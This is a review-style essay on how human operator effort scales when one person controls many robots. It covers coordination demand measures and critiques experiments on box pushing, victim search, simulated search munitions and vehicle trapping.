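No published work on this taxonomy has measured an exponent for the O(>n) class. Sycara and Lewis label their curves "hypothesized", and Kolling and colleagues redraw them with a horizontal line for the operator's cognitive limit but no data. Sycara and Lewis also left the class out of their research programme because earlier experiments suggested that such control was extremely difficult even with few robots. The box-pushing experiment used two robots throughout, so it could show that coordination takes substantial operator effort but not how that effort grows with team size.

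*Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) provides the nearest data on attacks. Manual planning time rose steadily by 5.5 seconds per added munition from 4 to 16 munitions, but the attacks became less simultaneous.

A fall in performance with larger teams does not prove that operator effort grows faster than in proportion to the number of robots. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, had people search with 4, 8 and 12 robots that worked mostly independently. Performance rose from four robots to eight and fell from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout. Even if effort grows only proportionally, the operator eventually runs out of time, and performance then depends on how well they choose which robots to neglect.

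Operators also adapt before they run out of time. Sycara and Lewis report that performance per robot declines smoothly as a team grows, whereas fan-out would predict a sudden drop past the limit. They attribute this to operators giving each robot more attention in slack periods and leaving it alone longer in busy ones. An experimenter who timed only the operator's actions would therefore miss the demand that appears as worse performance. To measure the exponent, an experimenter would have to test several team sizes with the same interface and find how much operator time each needed to reach the same standard.

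Even if the exponent were known, it would not be enough to determine the span of control. Suppose one form of control takes 60 seconds per vehicle and another takes 2 seconds times the square of the number of vehicles. The second grows faster, but with ten vehicles it takes 200 seconds and the first takes 600. The second takes longer only above 30 vehicles. One person seldom directs that many individually, so the time each command takes can matter as much as how fast the total grows.

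### Task or division of labour

The order of growth in operator effort depends on how the operator controls the vehicles, although Sycara and Lewis write of "O(n) tasks" and "O(>n) tasks". In their own example, an operator who draws the search area and leaves the routes to software has O(1) control, but one who plots a route for each aircraft over the same area has O(n) control. They also class formation following as O(1), although the vehicles cooperate tightly. Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, describe how the operator steers one robot and the others take their places around it.

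Goodrich and colleagues give a more exact condition for the third class, O(>n), in which robots must coordinate carefully and "the human is responsible for managing the coordination". Kolling and colleagues make the same distinction, based on whether software handles the interactions between robots. By this account, box pushing is O(1) if the robots keep the box straight and O(>n) if the operator does. The task still matters because it determines how much coordination is needed and how hard that coordination is to automate.

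A mission can combine tasks from several classes. An operator may send twenty aircraft to search an area with one command and then have to check each possible target they report. Sycara and Lewis class approving targets and identifying victims as O(n), so the effort for the whole mission grows at least in proportion to the number of aircraft, if each finds about as much as the others. In a 2016 talk, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara said that 77% of the human effort in operations with the Predator, a large military drone, went into using the information it collected. Automating only the commands would not reduce that work.

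Kolling and colleagues add that when an operator divides a swarm and commands the parts separately, the effort grows at a rate somewhere between O(1) and O(n), "or potentially worse". Commanding three sub-swarms in separate areas is like commanding three independent vehicles. If the sub-swarms have to converge on one place together, the operator has to time their arrival, as with three aircraft.

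### What constant effort costs

By handing coordination to software, an operator can keep effort constant, or O(1), as vehicles are added, but can then give only the orders that the software's designers provided for. Sycara and Lewis point out that the designers have already fixed the vehicles' goals and behaviour, except in limited cases such as moving a whole swarm to a new place.

Software for cooperating vehicles can be role-based or swarm-based. In role-based systems, vehicles agree on a team plan and divide up its roles, as with plays, the predefined team manoeuvres that an operator starts with one command. These systems can carry out elaborate plans, but the messages they need slow them down prohibitively as the team grows. Smaller subteams can still form and coordinate within a very large population. In a swarm, each vehicle responds only to its neighbours, so size is much less of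 a problem, but the group's behaviour emerges from rules fixed at design time, and an operator has difficulty changing it during a mission.

Goodrich and colleagues found a similar trade-off in earlier work on plays. Researchers had used simple plays, such as grouping and searching, with 50 to 200 simulated robots, and more complicated ones, such as coordinated rendezvous and formation following, with smaller teams.

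An operator who uses a single command can lose the choice of which vehicles carry it out. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a field system with a "Surveil" tactic for watching the outside of a building. The software chooses the aircraft based on where their cameras point, so an operator who wants a particular aircraft there for some other reason has to find another way to send it.

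Suppose a play makes four aircraft reach a target together, and the operator wants the fourth to arrive 90 seconds later to photograph the result. If the play has a setting for this, the change takes a few seconds. Otherwise the operator has to time the aircraft by hand, and effort again grows with the number of aircraft at the rate the play was meant to avoid. The operator would also be taking over at an awkward moment, with little recent practice and perhaps little idea of why each aircraft was where it was. Adding settings makes the play more flexible but gives the operator more to understand and choose.

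### Extra operators

When vehicles are independent, a second operator can take half of them, which Sycara and Lewis list as a benefit of O(n) control. Two operators have time for 120 corrections in ten minutes, so under the first assumption in the table of corrections they can run 120 vehicles, where one operator could run 60. If each disturbance requires correcting all the partners, a second operator raises the limit only from eight vehicles to eleven, because twelve would need 132 corrections. In the cascade, the limit rises from nine to ten, and no number of operators could keep up with eleven.

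Those figures assume that operators share the work without having to talk to each other. Eight vehicles that all depend on one another form 28 pairs. If two operators take four vehicles each, 12 pairs stay within one operator's group and 16 are split. With four operators taking two each, only four pairs stay together and 24 are split. Whenever a correction affects a split pair, one operator has to tell the other, who must understand the message and act in time. Herbert Simon made a related objection to small spans of control in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946). They add layers of management, and a matter between two people in different groups has to go up to a superior they share.

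Adding operators has limited benefit even when the vehicles are independent. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people use six robots to look for bombs in five buildings. People working alone found an average of 5 bombs in twenty minutes, and members of two-person teams found 3.56 each, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whetten and colleagues attribute the lack of further gain to "task saturation", because with only five buildings, keeping more robots active did not speed up the search much. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, Lee, Chien and colleagues (2009) gave pairs of operators 24 robots. Pairs who took 12 robots each searched slightly more ground than pairs who shared all 24, but found no more victims.

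Extra operators are therefore most useful where the team divides into parts that seldom affect each other. Two formations searching separate valleys can each have an operator, for the same reason that Graicunas's general could command three brigades. If two operators split one formation, they would have to coordinate with each other on the links between vehicles that need the quickest corrections.

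## Experiments that measured coordination demand

The worked examples so far used invented figures for the time that partners need from an operator. *Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams* (Wang and Lewis, 2007) reports two laboratory experiments that measured this time in people who controlled simulated robots. The robots cooperated tightly to push boxes in the first experiment, and two types of robot cooperated weakly to search damaged buildings for victims in the second. The measure was coordination demand (CD), the share of a vehicle's neglect time that the operator has to spend on its partners.

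### Pushing a box with two robots

Fourteen people aged 18 to 57, none of whom had controlled a robot before, pushed a box along a hallway with two simulated robots. The simulator, USARSim, runs on a commercial game engine and models how objects push and turn one another. It also delayed sensor data and commands, so operators had much the same difficulty as with physical robots. After eight minutes of training, each person had up to eight minutes in each of three conditions, in an order that varied between people.

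In one condition, participants steered two identical robots directly with on-screen controls equivalent to a joystick. In another, they could also set waypoints on a map, so both robots could move at once. The third condition kept the waypoints but replaced one robot with a faster, less capable three-wheeled robot.

Wang and Lewis measured participants' spare time by putting a simple matching task in a corner of the screen and asking them to work on it whenever they were not busy with a robot.

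Wang and Lewis predicted a coordination demand (CD) of 1 under joystick control, because the box stops as soon as the operator leaves both robots alone. They expected waypoints to bring CD below 1, and robots of different types to need more coordination than identical ones because unequal pushes turn the box more often.

Under joystick control, none of the fourteen participants managed to do any of the matching task. Coordination demand (CD) was therefore 1 for everyone, as was team attention demand (TAD), the share of the operator's time that the team takes. With waypoint control, participants had free time, and they had the most when the two robots were identical. Replacing one of the two with the three-wheeled robot raised TAD (p = 0.045) and the CD of the robot that remained (p = 0.034).

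Other results fitted less well. The three-wheeled robot's CD was only marginally higher than that of the identical robots (p = 0.084). Within the unlike pair, the two robots' CDs did not differ detectably (p = 0.79), although the researchers had expected the slower robot to have the higher CD. For 5 of the 14 participants, the three-wheeled robot had the higher CD instead.

The researchers explained this by three ways in which people handled the pair. Some always gave both robots new waypoints together, which made the two CDs similar. Some gave the faster robot short paths so that it would not get ahead, so it needed frequent attention. This raised the slower robot's CD, because a robot's CD counts the time spent on its partner. Others gave both robots paths of equal length and then had to keep helping the slower one catch up, which raised the faster robot's CD. The explanation is plausible,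 but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. If it is right, CD depends as much on how a person runs the vehicles as on the vehicles themselves.

### How much of the demand came from coordination

The paper's abstract describes the results as "consistent with the model's predictions", and the conditions did fall in the predicted order. But the joystick result, the clearest of them, is weak evidence about coordination. Driving a single robot by joystick takes nearly all of a person's attention, so someone driving two robots on unrelated errands would have had no time for the matching task either. The experiment did not include that condition, so it cannot separate the work of keeping the box straight from the ordinary work of driving.

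In *Web-based Experiment on Human Performance in Dual-Robot Teleoperation*, Wan and Zhou (2022) had four people push a box past four obstacles in a browser game, three times with one robot and three times with two. Two robots could push the box 50% faster than one, so a perfectly coordinated pair would have needed about two-thirds of the single robot's time. On average the pair took 34.3% longer than the single robot, or about twice as long as the ideal pair. The difficulty of steering two robots at once more than cancelled the extra power. These results come from just four people's first three attempts with each setup, and Wan and Zhou recorded only completion times, which don't show how the operators divided their attention.

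The evidence about unlike robots is suggestive. Both significant differences had p-values close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and a strict correction for the five comparisons would require p-values below 0.01. However, the robots' behaviour was consistent with these differences. The speed of the box showed frequent bumping with unlike robots, and cooperation was poorest in that condition.

CD can fall because coordination has become easier, or because the operator accepts poorer performance and leaves the vehicles alone for longer. One participant's CD fell from 0.17 with identical robots to 0.11 with unlike ones, which the researchers attributed to the person settling for a merely adequate result.

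The researchers give individual waypoint figures only for that participant and one other, whose CDs were 0.23 and 0.22, and they singled out both as unusual. Still, all four values are far below 1. Sycara and Lewis cited this experiment when they left O(>n) control out of their research, but their pessimism fits joystick control much better than waypoint control. Some of the difference is due to software. The robots followed waypoints by themselves, and a safeguard stopped any robot that tilted the box. Without the safeguard, operators would probably have had to intervene more often.

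### A search with six robots

Most missions need looser cooperation than box pushing, often between vehicles with different abilities. In the victim search, 19 people aged 19 to 33, again without experience of robots, each ran six simulated robots. Three robots built a map with laser scanners but had no cameras. The other three, a smaller model, had only cameras. Participants found victims with the camera robots and then marked each victim's position on the map, which they could do only if a mapping robot had already covered that area.

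The buildings were mazes of desks, cabinets and bricks with ten victims in each. Participants trained for 15 to 20 minutes and then searched for 15 minutes in each of three conditions. In one, the scanners reached 20 metres, which gave the camera robots a lot of freedom. In another, the scanners reached only 5 metres, so the mapping robots had to stay closer to the camera robots. In the last, the scanners also reached 5 metres, but each mapping robot automatically followed the camera robot it was paired with.

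The researchers expected the shorter-range scanners to spread coordination demand more evenly between the two types of robot, because participants would have to keep moving the mapping robots to suit the camera robots. They also expected teams with lower coordination demand to perform better.

### Coordination demand for a type of vehicle

The definition used for box pushing does not apply directly to this team, because a robot's partner is less obvious among six robots than between two. A camera robot may work with one mapping robot now and another later, and the operator can choose freely among robots of the same type. If the operator used a robot once and then ignored it because another was closer, its neglect time would appear very long.

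The solution was to calculate an average CD for each type instead of one for each robot. For a type with m robots, let T be the length of the session, L the number of times the operator interacted with any robot of the type, and l_max the largest number of interactions with any one of them. Occupied time is the total time spent on all other types, shared out over the interactions with this one:

OT = (total interaction time with other types)/L

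For neglect time, the calculation starts from the average gap between interactions with the type, T/L. If the operator attends to all m robots equally, each robot waits m such gaps for its next turn. If the operator uses only one robot, it waits one. To cover the cases in between, the researchers defined a weight for how evenly the operator used the robots:

w = L/(m × l_max)

The product w × m is then the equivalent number of evenly used robots. Three robots with 10, 10 and 1 interactions count as 2.1 robots, so the nearly ignored one has little influence. Multiplying T/L by w × m gives T/l_max, which is the average time from one interaction to the next with the busiest robot. Subtracting the interaction itself leaves the neglect time:

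NT = T/l_max − IT

As before, CD = OT/NT.

Suppose the operator interacts with each mapping robot 10 times, for 6 seconds each, and with each camera robot 20 times, for 8 seconds each, in a 900-second session.

| | Mapping robots | Camera robots |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with the type | 30 | 60 |
| Total time on the type | 180 s | 480 s |
| Occupied time | 480/30 = 16 s | 180/60 = 3 s |
| Neglect time | 900/10 − 6 = 84 s | 900/20 − 8 = 37 s |
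| CD | 0.19 | 0.08 |

These figures are close to the real ones the researchers give as typical for the 20-metre condition, 0.185 for mapping robots and 0.06 for camera robots. The mapping robots have the higher CD because each one opens up a large area, and the operator then has to make several camera movements. Moving a camera robot creates less follow-up work with the mapping robots.

The type-level figure differs in meaning from the CD for a pair. In the example, the operator is busy for 660 of the 900 seconds. During one mapping robot's 84 seconds of neglect, the operator spends 48 seconds on camera robots and 12 on the other two mapping robots, so only 24 seconds, or 29%, are free. A CD of 0.19 would imply 81%, because the formula counts only a third of the camera work against each mapping robot and none of the time spent on the other mapping robots.

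For the same reason, the type-level CD does not reach 1 when the operator has no time left. If each camera interaction took 12 seconds instead of 8, the operator would be busy for all 900 seconds, and the mapping robots' CD would be 0.29. A CD of 0.19 in the search is therefore not comparable to a CD of 0.19 in box pushing.

CD can also rise when the operator has less to do. With the original figures, if the operator ignores one mapping robot completely, occupied time becomes 480/20, or 24 seconds, and CD is again 0.29, even though the operator has 60 more seconds free than before.

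The formula counts all time spent on other robot types as coordination, whatever the operator was doing. If a camera robot gets caught on a chair, the minute spent freeing it raises the mapping robots' CD, although no mapping robot was involved. Time spent dividing the building among the three mapping robots does not count, although it is coordination by any ordinary definition. The formula explicitly assumes that every type depends on every other, which is reasonable for two types that need each other to mark a victim. In a larger team, the formula would count more and more unrelated work as coordination.

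### Longer sensors and automatic pairing

Two participants failed to do the task properly, one because she thought she was supposed to mark camera robots instead of victims. The researchers excluded both from the performance comparisons but apparently included them in the statistics for CD and control time, which have degrees of freedom corresponding to all 19 participants.

| Measure | 20 m scanners compared with 5 m | Automatic pairing compared with separate control (both 5 m) |
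|---|---|---|
| Victims found | More (p = 0.004) | Marginally more (p = 0.07) |
| Area explored | More (p = 0.007) | No difference |
| Time spent controlling robots | Marginally more (p = 0.054) | Less (p = 0.003) |
| CD of mapping robots | Higher (p = 0.023) | Not calculated |
| CD of camera robots | No difference (p = 0.884) | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Automatic pairing had by far the strongest effect on CD. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives the size of a change relative to how much it varied from person to person. This ratio is about 1.6 for the camera robots' CD and about 0.5 for victims found. Pairing clearly changed what operators did, but the evidence that it helped them find victims is weak.

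The drop in CD was also nearly inevitable, because the camera robots' CD consists of time spent on mapping robots, and in this condition the mapping robots followed by themselves. The drop shows that the measure responds when software takes over coordination, as any usable measure must. The shorter total control time is better evidence that the pairing relieved the operator, because that time would not have fallen if people had spent what they saved on the camera robots. Of the 19 participants, 12 thought the pairing had improved their performance, 5 saw no difference and 2 thought it had made things worse.

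People interacted with camera robots 2.31 times for each mapping interaction when the mapping robots had 20-metre scanners and 1.9 times when they had 5-metre scanners (p = 0.042). The researchers had predicted this difference. A robot that maps more ground at once gives the operator more places to send cameras, so more camera work follows each mapping command.

Higher CD is hard to interpret as a drawback here, because people found more victims and explored more ground in the condition where CD for mapping robots was higher, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Most participants (74%) said that the long-range scanners made it easier to coordinate the two types of robot. Operators with long-range scanners seem to have been occupied for longer than those with short-range scanners because they had more that was worth inspecting.

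The researchers also saw no relationship between CD and the number of victims found. They attributed this to strategy, because participants quickly learned to control the two types of robot together but took longer to work out which areas to search and how to route the robots, and those choices had a large effect on the result. Two people could spend the same share of time on coordination but find different numbers of victims because one searched empty rooms.

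Coordination demand (CD) was more useful for identifying sessions in which something had gone wrong. When the researchers plotted performance against the mapping robots' CD and the total time spent on control, three sessions stood out, and the recorded maps showed why. In one, a robot had become stuck on a desk after five minutes. In another, the participant had used two robots for the first five minutes and then abandoned them. In the third, the participant had ignored two camera robots throughout.

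### Time spent and commands given

The longer scanners demanded more of the operator when measured by time, but less when measured by the number of interactions. People interacted with the mapping robots more often when the scanners were short (p = 0.024) and equally often with the camera robots (p = 0.97). The average interaction was longer with the 20-metre scanners, by 1.5 seconds for a mapping robot and 1.0 second for a camera robot. The researchers think people drew longer paths to build larger maps.

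Coordination demand can be measured by time or by number of interactions, and neither measure is wrong. An operator who draws a long path every minute and one who gives a short command every 15 seconds may be busy for the same total time, but the second has to switch attention four times as often and recall each time what the robot was doing. The researchers suggested that time suits continuous work such as joystick control, and that the number of interactions may suit quick commands better. They left a version of the model based on the number of interactions to future work. Until someone chooses between the two measures, a designer can conclude from the same session either that better sensors ease coordination or that they don't.

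They also suggested that a team might do well with twice as many camera robots as mapping robots, since people controlled about two camera robot movements for each mapping command. This ratio shows where operators' attention went, but not that more camera robots would find more victims. The operator already neglected some of the three available, and each new one would need attention too.

### Attention that leaves no trace in the log

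In the search experiment, the researchers calculated CD from a log of commands and their times. Operators give no commands while they study a video image or work out which robot should go through a doorway, so this time counts as free unless the log records it as control. The uncounted time could be large if, as Olsen and Wood believed, most of an interaction goes to thinking. The box-pushing experiment partly addressed this problem with the matching task, which people could not do while concentrating on the robots.

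The researchers accepted that time alone was too narrow a basis for judging a whole system, and proposed adding measures of mental demand, the operator's understanding of the situation, the robots' abilities and autonomy, and the difficulty of the task and its surroundings. But because CD needs only a record of who controlled which robot and when, a researcher can calculate it for aircraft, boats or ground robots without redefining it.

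*Survey of metrics for human-robot interaction* (Murphy and Schreckenghost, 2013) collected 42 measures from 29 papers and found that many of them had no general method of measurement. Coordination demand has one, though the type-level version needs a better account of which attention counts as coordination.

### Later use of the measure

No other research group appears to have repeated either experiment, and no single measure has replaced CD. The Pittsburgh researchers and their partners at Carnegie Mellon University continued to work on CD briefly, in *Assessing measures of coordination demand based on interaction durations* (Lewis and Wang, 2008) and *Experiments in Coordination Demand for MultiRobot Systems* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2008). Their later experiments mostly used robots that worked almost independently. *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot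 Teams* (Wang, Lewis and Chien, 2010) repeats the finding that two robots pushing a box under joystick control leave the operator no time for anything else, but it evaluates its own 24-robot teams by victims found, area explored and accuracy in marking positions.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that the timing of demands, which CD does not measure, could matter a lot. They expect cooperative events to vary greatly in length, which makes them hard to schedule. They cite earlier work in which even moderate variation in neglect time could leave an operator waiting 90% of the time.

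Elsewhere, researchers have mostly used other measures. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 studies in which one person ran several robots. Of the 22 that measured workload, 18 used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task felt. Other studies recorded waiting times, situation awareness or fan-out, and coordination demand does not appear in the review's lists of measures. The review excluded military studies and swarms with a common goal, so it would have missed some of the work in which vehicles cooperate most.

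Designers of cooperating systems tend to ask whether an interface works better than the alternative. In *GHOST in the Robots* (2026), novices used two real robots to hand over a plush toy and to pick up and place a box, working either through a virtual-reality system or by switching between two tablets. The researchers measured success, completion time and usability, the last by questionnaire. Novices succeeded 1.6 times as often with the virtual-reality system on the toy task and four times as often on the box task. These results can help a designer choose between the two interfaces, but they don't show whether the operator could have run a third robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a military swarm system, does address how many robots an operator can control, but it uses command complexity and fan-out rather than coordination demand.

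Two proposals come closer to replacing coordination demand, though neither was designed to. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) introduced five measures of teamwork for groups of several people and several robots and applied them to a case study of spacecraft maintenance. The new measures captured aspects of the interaction that performance and efficiency measures had missed, and the paper recommends using both kinds together.

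*A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025) describes coordination between a person and a rover using two quantities, how far ahead the operator plans and how much information the two exchange. Shorter plans are easier to make but require more frequent exchanges. With too few exchanges, the rover acts on outdated information and enters unsafe ground, while too many give the operator unnecessary work. Operators in the victim search made a similar choice when they drew longer, less frequent paths for robots with long-range scanners. Keeping the two quantities separate avoids the conflict between time and number of commands, because such a change appears as a trade-off between them instead of a rise or fall in one demand score.

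## Experiments on coordinated attack

Sycara and Lewis used timing a simultaneous attack as their example of control in which the operator's effort grows faster than the number of vehicles. In the 2009 study by Carretta and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, participants directed simulated munitions, sometimes timing such an attack themselves and sometimes leaving the timing to software.

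A wide area search munition is a cross between an uncrewed aircraft and a bomb. It flies over an area, looks for targets and attacks one. *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (Sycara and Scerri, 2009) describes the earliest design, which had a small turbojet engine, up to 30 minutes of powered flight and a laser radar for recognising targets. It flew a programmed search pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel, and its designers meant it to work independently. Later designers wanted the munitions to coordinate with each other and with an operator. *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (Scerri, Liao and colleagues, 2004) reports a simulation of 200 munitions that coordinated among themselves in support of a crewed aircraft, and found that key algorithms for small teams failed in very large ones. The Air Force study used at most 16 munitions, but it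 measured what a person could do with them.

### Directing munitions by hand and with software

The participants were twelve men aged 20 to 45, civilian and military employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Each worked at a laptop that showed 4, 8 or 16 munitions and an equal number of targets on a map. They examined still laser-radar images of possible targets, with reference pictures on a poster beside the screen, and used a mouse to designate targets and assign munitions. After practice, each man completed nine trials by hand and nine with software for each number of munitions.

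Under manual control, the operator authorised each attack separately, and the munition flew straight to its target. He could not set an arrival time, so to make two munitions arrive together he would have had to send the one with the longer flight first and delay the other by the difference in flight time. With the software, he could request an arrival time, and no munition attacked until he had authorised all of them. The software then gave some munitions longer paths so that they would all arrive together.

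| Average result | By hand: 4 | 8 | 16 | With software: 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority targets hit | 3.27 | 6.55 | 12.52 | 3.33 | 6.66 | 12.30 |
| Spread of arrival times (s) | 10.2 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Planning time (s) | 39.4 | 61.3 | 105.2 | 22.5 | 36.0 | 70.2 |
| Completion time (s) | 63.1 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 117.2 | 124.6 | 148.1 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.8 | 39.0 | 51.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 | 21.2 |
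| Self-rated ability to attack simultaneously (1 to 5) | 4.17 | not asked | 1.50 | 4.83 | not asked | 3.83 |

Neither the conference paper nor the laboratory's longer account, *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009), gives a unit for the times, but they must be seconds. In seconds, the planning and completion times add up to about 2.3 hours of test trials per person, whereas in minutes the total would be nearly six days.

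The spread is the standard deviation of the arrival times, or roughly how much a typical munition's arrival time differed from the group's average. If 16 munitions arrive at even intervals, a spread of 27 seconds means the last arrives about a minute and a half after the first, while the software's spread of 9 seconds means a gap of about half a minute.

The number of high-priority targets hit did not differ significantly between hand control and software at any team size. Nearly every munition hit either a high-priority or a low-priority target. With 16 munitions, the average was 15.93 hits by hand and 15.99 with software. At that size, the software group made 0.28 more low-priority hits, a statistically significant difference, but operators working by hand hit 0.22 more high-priority targets, so the difference is hardly an advantage for the software. Participants made only two false alarms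 in the whole experiment.

The software controlled arrival times better than people did by hand at every group size. By hand, the spread in arrival times nearly tripled between 4 and 16 munitions. The software also did worse with 16, about as badly as people did by hand with four. It missed the requested arrival time by an average of 2.0 seconds with four munitions, 1.3 with eight and 8.6 with 16. Carretta and colleagues think the figure for eight may be low because the targets in that condition were closer together. This difference in layout makes it harder to isolate the effect of the number of munitions.

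Participants rated directing 16 munitions with software as less demanding (21 on the NASA Task Load Index) than directing four by hand (29). The software reduced workload by 15 points with four munitions and 30 points with 16.

### Why hand control finished sooner

Completion time, measured from authorisation to the last hit, was about twice as long with the software. Carretta and colleagues explain that a munition under manual control flew directly to its target as soon as the operator authorised it. With the software, the attack waited for the last authorisation, and some munitions then took a longer path so that all would arrive together.

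The software shortened planning but lengthened the flights by more. Planning time ends at authorisation, when completion time begins, so their sum roughly covers the period from selecting the first target to hitting the last. By hand, this took 102, 127 and 180 seconds for the three team sizes. With the software, it took 140, 161 and 218 seconds, which is 34 to 38 seconds longer.

The better method therefore depends on the purpose of the attack. Hand control was better for hitting every target as soon as possible. Carretta and colleagues point out that synchrony matters when the attacker has to limit an adversary's time to respond to the first strike. Under hand control with 16 munitions, the adversary could have had more than a minute.

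### Simultaneity as a measure of performance

Someone who counted only hits would conclude that one person can direct 16 munitions by hand, and perhaps more, since nearly all 16 hit a target. But the task also included arriving together, so the span of control depends on how much spread is acceptable. Going by the averages, these are the largest of the three tested sizes that would meet various standards:

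| Largest acceptable spread | By hand | With software |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 16 | 16 |
| 20 seconds | 8 | 16 |
| 10 seconds | none | 16 |
| 5 seconds | none | 8 |

The same twelve men with the same laptop could be said to have a span of 16 or of fewer than four. Hand control just misses the ten-second standard even at four munitions. These are group averages, so a commander who needed to meet a given standard on nearly every attack would have to accept a smaller span.

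Operators' opinions would have been only a partial substitute for timing the arrivals, because participants recognised a large failure of synchrony but largely overlooked a moderate one. After each trial, they rated their confidence in their decisions about targets, the part of the job that went well. The average was 4.75 out of 5, and even with 16 munitions controlled by hand it was 4.33. When Carretta and colleagues asked directly about attacking simultaneously, the rating for controlling 16 munitions by hand was only 1.50, midway between "poor" and "fair". With four munitions, participants rated their ability by hand at 4.17, better than "very good", although their arrivals were more than four times as spread out as the software's.

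The standard deviation has its own weakness, because quite different attacks can produce the same figure. If 15 munitions arrive together and a sixteenth arrives a minute later, the standard deviation is 14.5 seconds. It is also 14.5 seconds if all 16 arrive at even intervals over 47 seconds. In the first attack, one target gets a minute's warning and the other 15 get none, whereas in the second, most targets get some warning. Reporting the gap between the first and last arrival, and how many munitions fell outside an agreed window, would distinguish the two.

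### Planning time per munition

Planning time per munition fell as the team grew, whereas it would have risen if effort had grown faster than the number of munitions. Planning by hand took 9.9 seconds per munition with four munitions, 7.7 with eight and 6.6 with 16. Planning with the software took 5.6, 4.5 and 4.4 seconds for the same team sizes.

Under hand control, the time per munition falls as munitions are added because the fixed starting time is spread over more of them. The total times almost exactly fit a rule of about 17.5 seconds to get started plus 5.5 seconds for each munition. Each added munition took the same extra time between 4 and 8 munitions as between 8 and 16, so there was no sign of faster-than-proportional growth.

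In the software condition, each extra munition added 3.4 seconds of planning time between 4 and 8 munitions and 4.3 seconds between 8 and 16. Three team sizes with different target layouts are too few to make much of this slight difference. It matters more that planning time grew even though the software handled the timing, because the operator still had to examine and authorise every target.

These figures are weaker evidence against faster-than-proportional growth than they first appear, because the quality of the attack fell as the team grew. Operators spent less time on each munition, and the munitions arrived at more scattered times. Operators may have given up synchrony to save time, or they may have had no practical way to achieve it.

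A rough calculation suggests that the operators did little to synchronise the attack. If an operator sent off each munition as soon as he had dealt with it, at even intervals over the planning time, and all the flights took equally long, the arrivals would have a spread of 11 seconds for four munitions, 18 for eight and 30 for 16. The measured spreads were 10, 18 and 27 seconds. Flights of unequal length would change the calculated numbers, so the close match is partly luck, but it is what one would expect if most of the spread came from handling the munitions one after another.

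If that is right, the spread grew with the team because a longer list takes longer to work through. In that case, the planning times show how long it takes to direct munitions in turn and give little information about how demanding it is to coordinate them. Measuring that demand would require a fixed standard for every team size, such as arrival within five seconds.

### Limits of the munitions task

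Twelve participants are enough to detect differences as large as those in arrival spread, but too few to show much about how operators vary. Planning for 16 munitions by hand took 105 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 51 seconds, so some of the men must have been far quicker than others. None of the published descriptions presents them as trained operators of such weapons. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021) had expert German Air Force pilots try out a way of delegating tasks to several uncrewed vehicles. Participants like these would better show how a military operator would cope with a synchronised attack.

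The task was also easier than the real job because operators identified targets from still images, which they almost always did correctly. In another experiment in the laboratory's longer account, 16 people looked for targets in video from small aircraft. Each target was on screen for an average of 2.6 seconds, and participants detected 72% of them on average. They rated the workload of watching four such videos at once at 55, slightly above the 51 for directing 16 munitions by hand. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but an operator who had to both find targets in moving video and time an attack would probably hit fewer targets and synchronize attacks less well.

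The most serious limit is that the hand-control condition had no tools for timing. Seven of the twelve participants left comments, some suggesting waypoints and timing points to help with simultaneous attack. A countdown showing when to release each munition might have removed much of the spread without any automatic planning. The experiment compared software that did all the timing with an interface that gave no timing help, so it cannot show how much of the gap a simple aid would close. Carretta and colleagues recommended further studies with more team sizes and with targets spread out or clustered.

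### Cornering a moving vehicle

An army experiment included the intermediate conditions that the munitions study lacked. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, had 28 people use four simulated ground robots to trap a truck moving through city streets at about 3 miles per hour. A map showed the truck's position, which an uncrewed aircraft overhead supplied. The trial ended when at least two robots had cornered the truck.

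The robots had to encircle the truck rather than strike it, and they did not have to arrive at the same instant. They still depended on one another, because the truck could escape through any unblocked exit and a second robot at a blocked exit was wasted. Each time the truck turned, several robots could need new routes at once.

The software, RoboLeader, calculated the route from every robot to every street junction by which the truck might escape. It sent the robot with the shortest route to its junction, then the next closest, and so on, and placed any remaining robots behind the truck. It repeated the calculation as the truck moved.

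| Condition | What the operator did | Participants who trapped the truck |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Set and revised every waypoint | 63% |
| Software planned routes | Chose where each robot should end up | 96% |
| Software planned routes, with a display of how well the robots were closing in | Chose where each robot should end up | 86% |
| Software planned everything | Accepted, changed or rejected the plan | 86% |

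Hand control was clearly worse than the three assisted conditions, which averaged 89% (p < 0.001). The differences among the assisted conditions amounted to about three people. Most of the improvement in captures appeared once the software planned the routes, even when the operator still decided where each robot should go.

Chen and colleagues also scored how well the robots closed off the truck's escape. The fully automatic condition scored significantly better than all the others, although it produced no more captures than the partly automatic ones. A slow truck can be trapped with a mediocre plan, and Chen and colleagues suggest that better plans would probably have led to more captures if the truck had been faster.

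The display of the robots' progress, which showed whether each robot was getting nearer to the truck and how many exits the plan covered, had little effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the map already gave people enough information. This is some reason for caution about the timing aids that the munitions participants asked for. The cases differ, however, because a map shows where a robot is but not how many seconds it will take to arrive.

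Assistance reduced workload from 64 to 58, far less than the 15 to 30 points in the munitions study, and the reduction was significant only when the three assisted conditions were taken together. Throughout the experiment, participants also had to find armed people in the video from the four robots, which the software could not do for them. They found between 61% and 64% of these people in every condition, and watching the video probably accounted for most of the remaining workload.

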